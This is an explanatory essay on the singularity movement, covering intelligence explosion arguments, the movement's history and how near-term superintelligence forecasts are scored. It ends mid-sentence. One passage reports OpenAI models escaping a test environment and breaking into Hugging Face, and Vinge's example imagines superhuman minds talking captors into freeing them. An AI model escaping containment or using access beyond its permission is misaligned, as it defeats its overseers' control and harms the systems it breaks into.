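# The singularity movement: whether forecasts of near-term superintelligence are premature, and why some developers want to build it first

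## What the singularity movement is and what it claims

The singularity movement is a loose group of writers, engineers and organisations who believe that people can build machines far more capable than humans, perhaps soon, and that deliberate action should determine the outcome. It is named after the technological singularity, a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond human prediction or control. In the 1990s, the people discussing this were mostly enthusiasts on internet mailing lists. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world was now in the singularity, and Elon Musk said much the same.

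The idea is older than the movement. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes this passage. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying in a 1950s conversation that accelerating technical progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Later writers adopted the word "singularity" but used it to mean different things.

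### Three meanings of one word

One meaning of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) began by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that the first one would be built in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also expected it to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction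 that has proved more accurate than his date.

Another meaning is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. It comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. If a mind outdid humans by a similar margin, he argued, the models people now use to think about the future would become worthless. He thought science-fiction writers noticed this first, because their most careful extrapolations kept running into something they could not imagine. He considered the superhuman mind essential, since without it even spectacular technology would bring only a glut of riches. He listed four ways to get one: a computer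 that is itself superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

The third meaning is steadily accelerating technology, and its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. His argument rests on the pace of innovation doubling every decade, which would make it about a thousand times faster after a century. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He noted that growth would stay finite even when its curve looked vertical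 on a graph. He expected most people to merge with their technology, and thought the change would look like a break in history only to those who had not.

Vinge used all three. He based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, his speed on Good's feedback loop, and his name for the event on the failure of prediction. The early *Singularitarian FAQ* also mixes them. It describes an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one, the third six months, and the infinite series would end within four years. Speed would become infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil says his own curve has no such point. In its next paragraph, the FAQ describes the singularity as a horizon.

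Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did more than anyone to turn the idea into a cause, found this mixing annoying and tried to undo it in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Under strong acceleration, technology follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. Under a strong horizon, nobody can predict anything past the arrival of smarter minds, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does. (The example only partly supports the claim, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win.) Under a strong explosion, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size,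 as in a nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, therefore contradicts both the strong horizon and the strong explosion.

The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, accepted Good's sense of the singularity but not Kurzweil's. It expected an intelligence explosion but said that it did not know exactly when. It suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" awaiting new insight, so it did not count on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to produce the explosion. Altman's remark of July 2026 is close to Kurzweil's sense. He described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point, which does not imply the explosion Good described.

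Which evidence is relevant also depends on what "singularity" means. Trend lines are direct evidence about acceleration but much weaker evidence about an explosion, which depends on whether AI gets better at AI research faster than the research gets harder. The horizon concerns what happens after superintelligence arrives, so it is not by itself a reason to doubt a forecast of when it will arrive.

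### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. A single system would count if it could keep a company's books, learn to draft its contracts and then plan its research, each about as well as a competent employee. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but was not AGI, because it could only play chess. A system that writes excellent code but cannot carry a project through several months is AGI under some definitions but not others, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless one knows which definition the forecaster used.

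Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics to negotiation. An AI that did AI research better than the best human researchers but was ordinary at everything else would not qualify. Such a system is called a superhuman AI researcher, and much of the debate is about how quickly it would lead to superintelligence.

Speed blurs the boundary between human and superhuman intelligence. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind different in kind. Vinge doubted that the weak version was the interesting case, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. But even the weak version worried him. He asked his readers to imagine being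 locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. For example, a system might invent a more efficient way to train AI, and the successor trained that way might invent a better one still. A chess program that grows stronger by playing against itself doesn't qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at making chess programs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three such loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, since training a new model takes far less time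 than building a chip factory.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until it produces superintelligence in a short time. Recursive self-improvement can also occur without an explosion, as Yudkowsky's comparison to a chain reaction shows. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 further improvements, there would be about ten in total, including the first, before the process died out. If the average were above one, the process would keep growing until something stopped it.

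### From hypothesis to movement

The word "singularitarian" came out of Extropianism, a movement of the late 1980s and 1990s whose members wanted to overcome human limits, including death. The Observer (1995) reported on their T-shirts, their special handshake and the new names some had adopted, such as Mark Plus. Plus coined "singularitarian", by most accounts in 1991, to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term quotes Yudkowsky's later recollection that Plus "didn't do much with it". When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed.

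In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then changed the meaning of "singularitarian" to require action as well as belief: a singularitarian is "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". The singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, which ruled out defining it as the fulfilment of a religious prophecy. It also had to be for everyone. Yudkowsky refused to call someone a singularitarian if she hoped to be the first to upload her mind to a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind, even though she would be working towards a singularity. A singularitarian could believe that the first group to develop AI would control the universe, as long as she was willing to let other singularitarians be that group.

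At this stage he argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He expected someone to create either a superweapon or a superintelligence sooner or later, and only the superintelligence could have a conscience. He also thought that delay would condemn people already alive to die of old age, and that enforcing it by coercion would drive the work into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

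The movement needed money as well as principles. In the announcement *LIST: Singularitarians*, the organiser of an early mailing list hoped to bring the "aspiring-but-poor Singularity enthusiast" and the "vaguely altruistic Internet tycoon" into one community, so that each might pick up some of the other's virtues. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It aimed to speed up the development of AI, and at first he intended to build the decisive system himself. Within months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of AI. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

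Kurzweil gave the word a much broader and less demanding meaning. In his 2005 book, a singularitarian is anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life, whether or not they act on it. In 2009 he and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited institute meant to teach graduates and executives to apply fast-improving technologies to large social problems. By 2013, some people used "singularitarian" for anyone who predicted a singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky had suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

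In December 2012 the Singularity Institute, the group most worried about an intelligence explosion, sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to the group behind Singularity University, which was most interested in accelerating technology. A month later the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Who holds these ideas now

The ideas have spread well beyond either organisation. Leaders of AI laboratories discuss them openly. Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity". Forecasters turn the hypothesis into timelines, the best of which give the probability of reaching a stated milestone by each date. Safety researchers study how superintelligent systems could go wrong and how people might keep control of them.

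Many of these people would object to being called singularitarians. Unease about such labels goes back to at least the 1990s. *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996), by a pseudonymous poster, replies to a message in which Yudkowsky told fellow enthusiasts to avoid the word "Extropian" unless necessary, since they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". "Singularitarian" later became embarrassing too, partly because critics compared the movement to a religion. A researcher today can expect an intelligence explosion and work full time on its consequences without using either term.

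People who expect superintelligence disagree about whether to welcome it. Some want it soon, as Kurzweil does and as Yudkowsky did in 2000. Others fear it, and Yudkowsky has long been one of them. His institute now calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vinge was uneasy too, but he thought a ban was hopeless because the competitive advantage of automation was so great that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He believed people could still influence the conditions under which superintelligence emerged.

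People can also both want superintelligence and fear it. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early, and he added a condition about keeping it under control. Several founders of AI laboratories hold both views today and, unlike Good, have the money and computers to act on them.

One dispute is whether the evidence supports forecasts of superintelligence within a few years. The other is whether people who think superintelligence is dangerous should build it anyway to prevent someone less careful, competent or trustworthy from building it first.

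## What it means to call a forecast premature

On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. A critic who calls this premature could mean that it will happen later, or that it could happen by then but Musk is too sure that it will. The critic could also mean that nobody knows enough to name a date, or that "anything digital" and "superhuman" are too vague for anyone to tell, when 2028 begins, whether he was right. Critics often switch between these objections, although evidence for one may not support another.

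### Four complaints and the evidence they need

Someone who calls a forecast premature accepts that people can estimate the date. The useful evidence is how far AI still has to go and how fast it is improving. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a benchmark to check the common prediction that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The agents finished about one in four assignments from working professionals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. That is far below the predicted level, but a single score doesn't show how fast agents are improving. A forecaster's earlier dates matter too. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction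 rampage*, describes Musk's new forecast as the old one with the date quietly pushed back to 2027.

Overconfidence is a separate fault, and the outcome of one forecast is little evidence of it. In late 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, as Inc. Russia reported. If the date passes without AGI, that will not show that 65 per cent was too high, because Legg gave that outcome a 35 per cent chance. To show overconfidence, a critic needs many forecasts by the same person, or an argument that the forecaster has left something out. The philosopher Dan Williams makes such an argument in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He argues that extreme events are rare, so the claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will come within a few years should start from a low probability, before anyone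 looks at the specific evidence. He does not say how low, and he does not consider the argument decisive.

Other critics think the evidence is too thin to support any date. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says he will consider only what AI does now, not what anyone predicts about it. He then offers a bet about the next three years, which is itself a prediction. His rule is hard to follow because ignorance is no reason to expect an event to be far off. Someone who knows so little that superintelligence seems equally likely to arrive in any year of the next century should still give it a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the next five years. Evidence too thin to support "by 2028" is also too thin to support "not this decade". To establish that the evidence is too thin, a critic has to show that forecasts of this kind have done no better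 than guesses, or that the trends behind them have no known connection to what they forecast.

None of these tests can be applied to a vague claim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. The figure is an estimate of progress, not a probability, and it has no date attached. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes it alongside a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI has already arrived. Huang meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that people who announce AGI have weakened the term. It used to mean flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and some now use it for high benchmark scores or for the ability to do a large share of paid work.

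A forecast is easier to judge if it states what would count as fulfilling it, by when, and who decides, though some judgement remains even then. One of the predictions for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* was about whether AI could make a decent visual novel, a simple story game, from a one-paragraph prompt. The game had to provide two hours of play and be similar in quality to the trashiest examples that dozens of people still buy. The forecaster based their own check partly on the opinion of two AI models and partly on a hunch that a model with good supporting software would succeed.

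### Direction, speed and scale

Williams instead separates the direction, speed and scale of each claim in what he calls the superintelligence perspective. This set of views holds that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. A person might agree that AI will do more and more AI research (direction) and still doubt that progress will become dramatically faster (speed) or that the resulting systems will be so powerful in every area (scale).

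Williams describes himself as a sceptic about the speed and scale of AI progress. He thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on those, and that the enthusiasts may well be right about its direction. This concession matters because a government with twenty years to prepare for very capable AI still has to prepare. But forecasters deserve only modest credit for predicting the direction, since "AI will keep improving" has been a safe bet for decades and the dispute about the next few years is almost entirely about speed and scale.

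A forecast can get the direction of progress right and the date wrong, as one of Aidan McLau's did. McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks this false. On 8 September 2026, about eight months after the forecast expired, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. Anyone who had dismissed the idea in 2024 would have scored better than McLau on the question despite understanding the situation less well.

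### Altman's "in the singularity"

On the Relentless podcast of 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", but he named no threshold that the world had crossed. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) connects the remark to his 2025 essay, in which he argued that humanity had already passed the "event horizon" and that change would come gradually as AI took on more research, coding and scientific work. On that reading his claim is hard to prove wrong, because a gradual process with no tipping point has no date on which a critic could say that it had failed to begin. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave only an 11 per cent chance to OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of the year, so either they did not take Altman to mean that AGI was about to arrive or they did not believe him.

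Six days later, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied with a definition of the singularity in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They attribute it to Vinge and take it to require that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and that the machine improve itself repeatedly. They find that neither condition is met. A language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, stay the same while it runs. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Riemer and Peter point out that the models learned nothing from doing so. Making a model smarter takes another training run, and people prepare the data and start the run. They also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but is hopeless at other things that any child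 can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent.

Riemer and Peter are right about weights, but the point proves less than they suggest. Recursive self-improvement requires only that models help build their successors, not that a model edit itself. They agree that models already generate training data and write some of the surrounding code, but say this still happens inside a loop that humans start. That leaves open how much of the work inside the loop humans still do. Their other argument is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. If the question of who is more intelligent has no answer, then nobody can say that AI has not surpassed people either. Comparing performance task by task avoids this problem, and the usual definition of superintelligence requires only that comparison.

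In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of these executives has defined the word, so he tests the available definitions himself. He argues that an age of abundance has not arrived and that technology has not escaped human control. People can still turn the systems off, and a person at OpenAI launched the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in without putting the ordinary safeguards in place. Humans have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects them to, and Marcus thinks they can still see some way into the future. He finds it "laughable" to think that Good's machine, which would far surpass every human at everything, already exists. He also cites employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and are now rehiring. The rehiring is decent evidence against abundance, but it has little bearing on whether AI research is accelerating.

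These are good answers to anyone who thinks AI already outperforms people in every area. But someone who means only that progress is following a steep, smooth curve can accept nearly all of them. Altman's statement withstands them because it commits him to very little, though the word "singularity" makes it sound like he is claiming far more.

### Marcus's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel that both men accept. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent. Fifty-four forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus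 and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17 per cent.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write a short biography or obituary without making anything up, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert: write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four would stretch the most proficient humans. Three of these are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, each with little or no human involvement. The fourth is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

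Marcus had predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. In his reply to Altman he counted "no more than two", but did not say which. On 2 September 2026 he wrote that the number "still looks to be approximately zero". The two counts are just compatible, but since AI did not get worse over the summer, the difference shows how much the count depends on the judgment of the person counting.

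There has been progress on the mathematical tasks since then. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes a physics student's loud public claim to have found a fatal flaw, and reports that experts think the proof has held up.

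This makes "approximately zero" hard to defend for the task of converting proofs. OpenAI had also fully formalised its Navier–Stokes result in Lean. Strictly, neither project matches the bet's test, because both formalised new arguments, and the bet requires converting existing proofs from twenty papers in different areas of mathematics and succeeding on all twenty. But Marcus and Brundage told the judges to ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, and a system that can formalise the Riemann hypothesis can probably formalise many ordinary papers.

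The discovery task is less clear. Few people would deny that the Riemann hypothesis is important enough, but the bet also requires "little or no human involvement". Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz calls Alpöge and Claude "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". A strict judge would probably say the task has not been met. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objects that the proof does not explain *why* the hypothesis is true, which also counts against calling it paradigm-shifting for now.

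Writing lags well behind. Zvi, a blogger who takes near-term superintelligence very seriously, judged that month in *AI #196*, his weekly survey of AI news, that AI was still "remarkably bad" at it. Whether AI can do the programming task depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs little invention. At 90 per cent reliability, the author expects the limit to be more like hours or days. The tasks that forbid invented facts also depend on reliability, since one good obituary doesn't show that the next will be accurate.

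So Marcus's September count was probably too low by late November, though "no more than two" may still be right on a strict reading. The terms of the bet also favour him, because if AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the unaided discoveries, only seven tasks remain, and Brundage needs eight. None of this refutes Altman, because the list tests for a high level of general intelligence, and AI progress could be accelerating with only two of the ten tasks done.

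### How to score a probability

The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. When scores are averaged over many questions, forecasters can expect to do best by giving the probabilities they actually believe, such as 70 per cent for an event they think has a 70 per cent chance.

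In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached gold in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

One score like this does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Events given a 2.3 per cent chance should therefore happen about once in 43 forecasts. Someone who makes 43 independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts at that level has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one such event happen. To detect bad calibration, one has to collect a forecaster's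 predictions and count how often the events happened.

The miss is still evidence, though. If a rival had given the same event a 50 per cent chance, the outcome was about 22 times as likely under the rival's view of AI (0.5 divided by 0.023), and an observer who had been undecided between the two should now lean heavily towards the rival.

The Brier score also penalises extreme confidence rather lightly. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi reports that Claude put the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. As a forecast of what happened, that scores 0.999, barely worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, although Claude's probability was 46 times smaller. A logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them better: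 3.8 for the superforecasters and 7.6 for Claude. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong, which seems about right for a forecast that superintelligence could never happen, if it does.

### Dates that came too early

Early predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the Singularity Institute once aimed for 2010. Vinge said he would be surprised if such a machine arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, which was the easier half of the forecast, and the window has about four years left. If 2030 passes without one, nobody will be able to score his forecast properly, because "surprised" could mean a probability of 20 per cent or of 1 per cent.

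Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and dates the singularity to 2045. Neither date has come, so his judgement can only be assessed from his smaller predictions for earlier years. In 2010 he graded 147 of the forecasts for 2009 that he had published in 1999, and found 127 of them, or 86 per cent, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, later asked volunteers to grade the predictions independently, and they found only about four in ten true or weakly true. When Armstrong did the same with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

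Much of the gap seems to come from wording. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text in 2009 by dictating it to a computer. A generous grader can give him credit because good dictation software existed by then, even though nearly everybody was still typing. On a strict reading, Kurzweil foresaw many inventions but expected people to adopt them much sooner than they did. This matters for 2045 because his forecast includes a transformation of human life as well as the arrival of intelligent machines.

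In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and the researchers reduced each timeline to a single date so they could compare them. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. The researchers found no support for a popular joke that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive just before they would die.

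If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all say "about twenty years", they are probably not basing their dates on much evidence about AI. This supports the complaint that the evidence was too thin, but it does not show that AI was or is far off, since forecasts made without much evidence are poor evidence either way. The pattern also does not fit the forecasts now in dispute very well. Legg gives most of his probability to the next couple of years, and he had kept to 2028 for more than a decade before that.

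### Sceptics and near-term forecasters

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament erred in the other direction, underestimating AI progress. Experts on AI did better than the superforecasters on the olympiad question but still gave the eventual outcome only an 8.6 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that, across the tournament's four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. These repeated errors in the same direction are much better evidence of a fault in the forecasting than the olympiad question alone. They are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would tend to get all four questions wrong.

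A week before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one around 2035, Zvi reports, though he thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier because many of them don't keep their numbers up to date. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". Within a week of the announcement, a prediction market's price for someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent. Zvi calls that an overreaction. People who have just been badly surprised by fast progress can become overconfident that more will follow.

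Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, probably has the best-known forecasting record among people who expect superintelligence soon. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 that predicted huge spending on ever larger models and common use of chatbots. Williams says it has "held up surprisingly well". The political predictions are harder to call accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories, but no such clear division has appeared.

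He and several colleagues published his more famous forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. In February 2026 AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, estimated that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described. At that pace, the 32 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become about 49, ending in spring 2029. This date is only approximate, because the scenario's last year depends on AI speeding up its own development, and slow early progress does not show whether that will happen. If the rest of the scenario is right, the forecast will have been about seventeen months early, a much smaller error than Good's.

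People close to the field can also underestimate its progress. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who works at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published predictions for that year. About a month later, the same forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

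### Who gets counted

These records are hard to compare, partly because some forecasts get more notice than others. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven predictions in September 2026, of which five had been settled and only one, the olympiad medal, had come true. The four misses include Musk's date of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site says it collects "the loudest" predictions, so their 20 per cent success rate is no guide to the accuracy of careful ones, and five is a tiny sample.

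Selective attention can also make a forecaster look more accurate. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to Kokotajlo's story because he later became well known and because much of it was right. Zvi gives another example. In July 2026, a pseudonymous writer called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is resolved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean organisations certified the real proof. The same story has somebody overturning Gödel's theorem the following February, so quoting only the first date would make Myk's foresight seem remarkable.

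Armstrong and Sotala's database has a similar weakness. People who think human-level AI is centuries away, or that nobody can predict when it will arrive, have little reason to publish a date, so the sample over-represents people who expected it within their readers' lifetimes.

Comparing failed AGI dates with surprising benchmark results would make enthusiasts look hasty and sceptics look slow even if both groups were equally skilled. AGI, on any demanding definition, has not arrived, so every predicted date that has passed was too early, while a prediction of 2100 cannot be shown to be too early for another 74 years. For milestones that AI has already passed, such as the olympiad, anyone who predicted a later date has already been shown to be wrong.

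Fixing the questions in advance, as the 2022 tournament did, removes some of this bias but leaves another that favours the enthusiasts. Organisers need questions they can settle within a few years, and competition problems with definite answers suit that need. AI has improved especially fast on problems whose answers a computer can check. A forecaster who did well on such questions may therefore still be too optimistic about research that depends on slow experiments, or about how quickly a new technology changes an economy.

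## Whether self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion

Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years assume that AI will speed up its own development, as it does in the last year of the *AI 2027* scenario. I. J. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Philosophers and economists have since shown that an explosion does not follow from this assumption alone, and have identified fairly clearly what else would have to be true.

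### The argument and its main premise

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a progression from human-level AI to AI above that level, and then to AI far above it. With Good's reasoning filled in, it goes like this:

1. People will build AI that is about as intelligent as they are.
2. Designing AI is one of the things that intelligent beings can do, so human-level AI will help to produce AI more intelligent than any human.
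3. More intelligent AI is better at designing AI, and each gain in ability buys a proportionate further gain.
4. Therefore a series of such gains will produce AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Many sceptics attack premise 1, but someone can accept that human-level AI is coming and still deny that an explosion would follow. Whether one would follow depends on premise 3, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose each AI designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. After 73 generations, AI will be a thousand times as capable as at the start. Now suppose the gains shrink by a tenth each time, to 9 per cent, then 8.1 per cent, and so on. Every AI still designs a better one, but none reaches 2.7 times the original level.

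Premise 3 also leaves out how long each generation takes. If each of the 73 generations took six months, the thousandfold gain would take more than 36 years, which most people would consider too slow to be an explosion.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right on both points, and the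 first is enough to reject the example, because one early success cannot show that gains will stay proportionate through a long series of improvements.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more detailed argument. Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing the effort put into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his models, the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He inferred the falling difficulty from Moore's Law, reasoning that if capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, improvement must be getting easier. But the effort was not constant. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept Moore's Law going only by spending far more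 on research.

### How the returns to research decide the outcome

An explosion can happen even if improvements get harder, rather than easier as in Bostrom's model, provided that AI researchers get better even faster. Economists compare these two rates with a number called the returns to research, or *r*.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let *I* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. The simplest model says that

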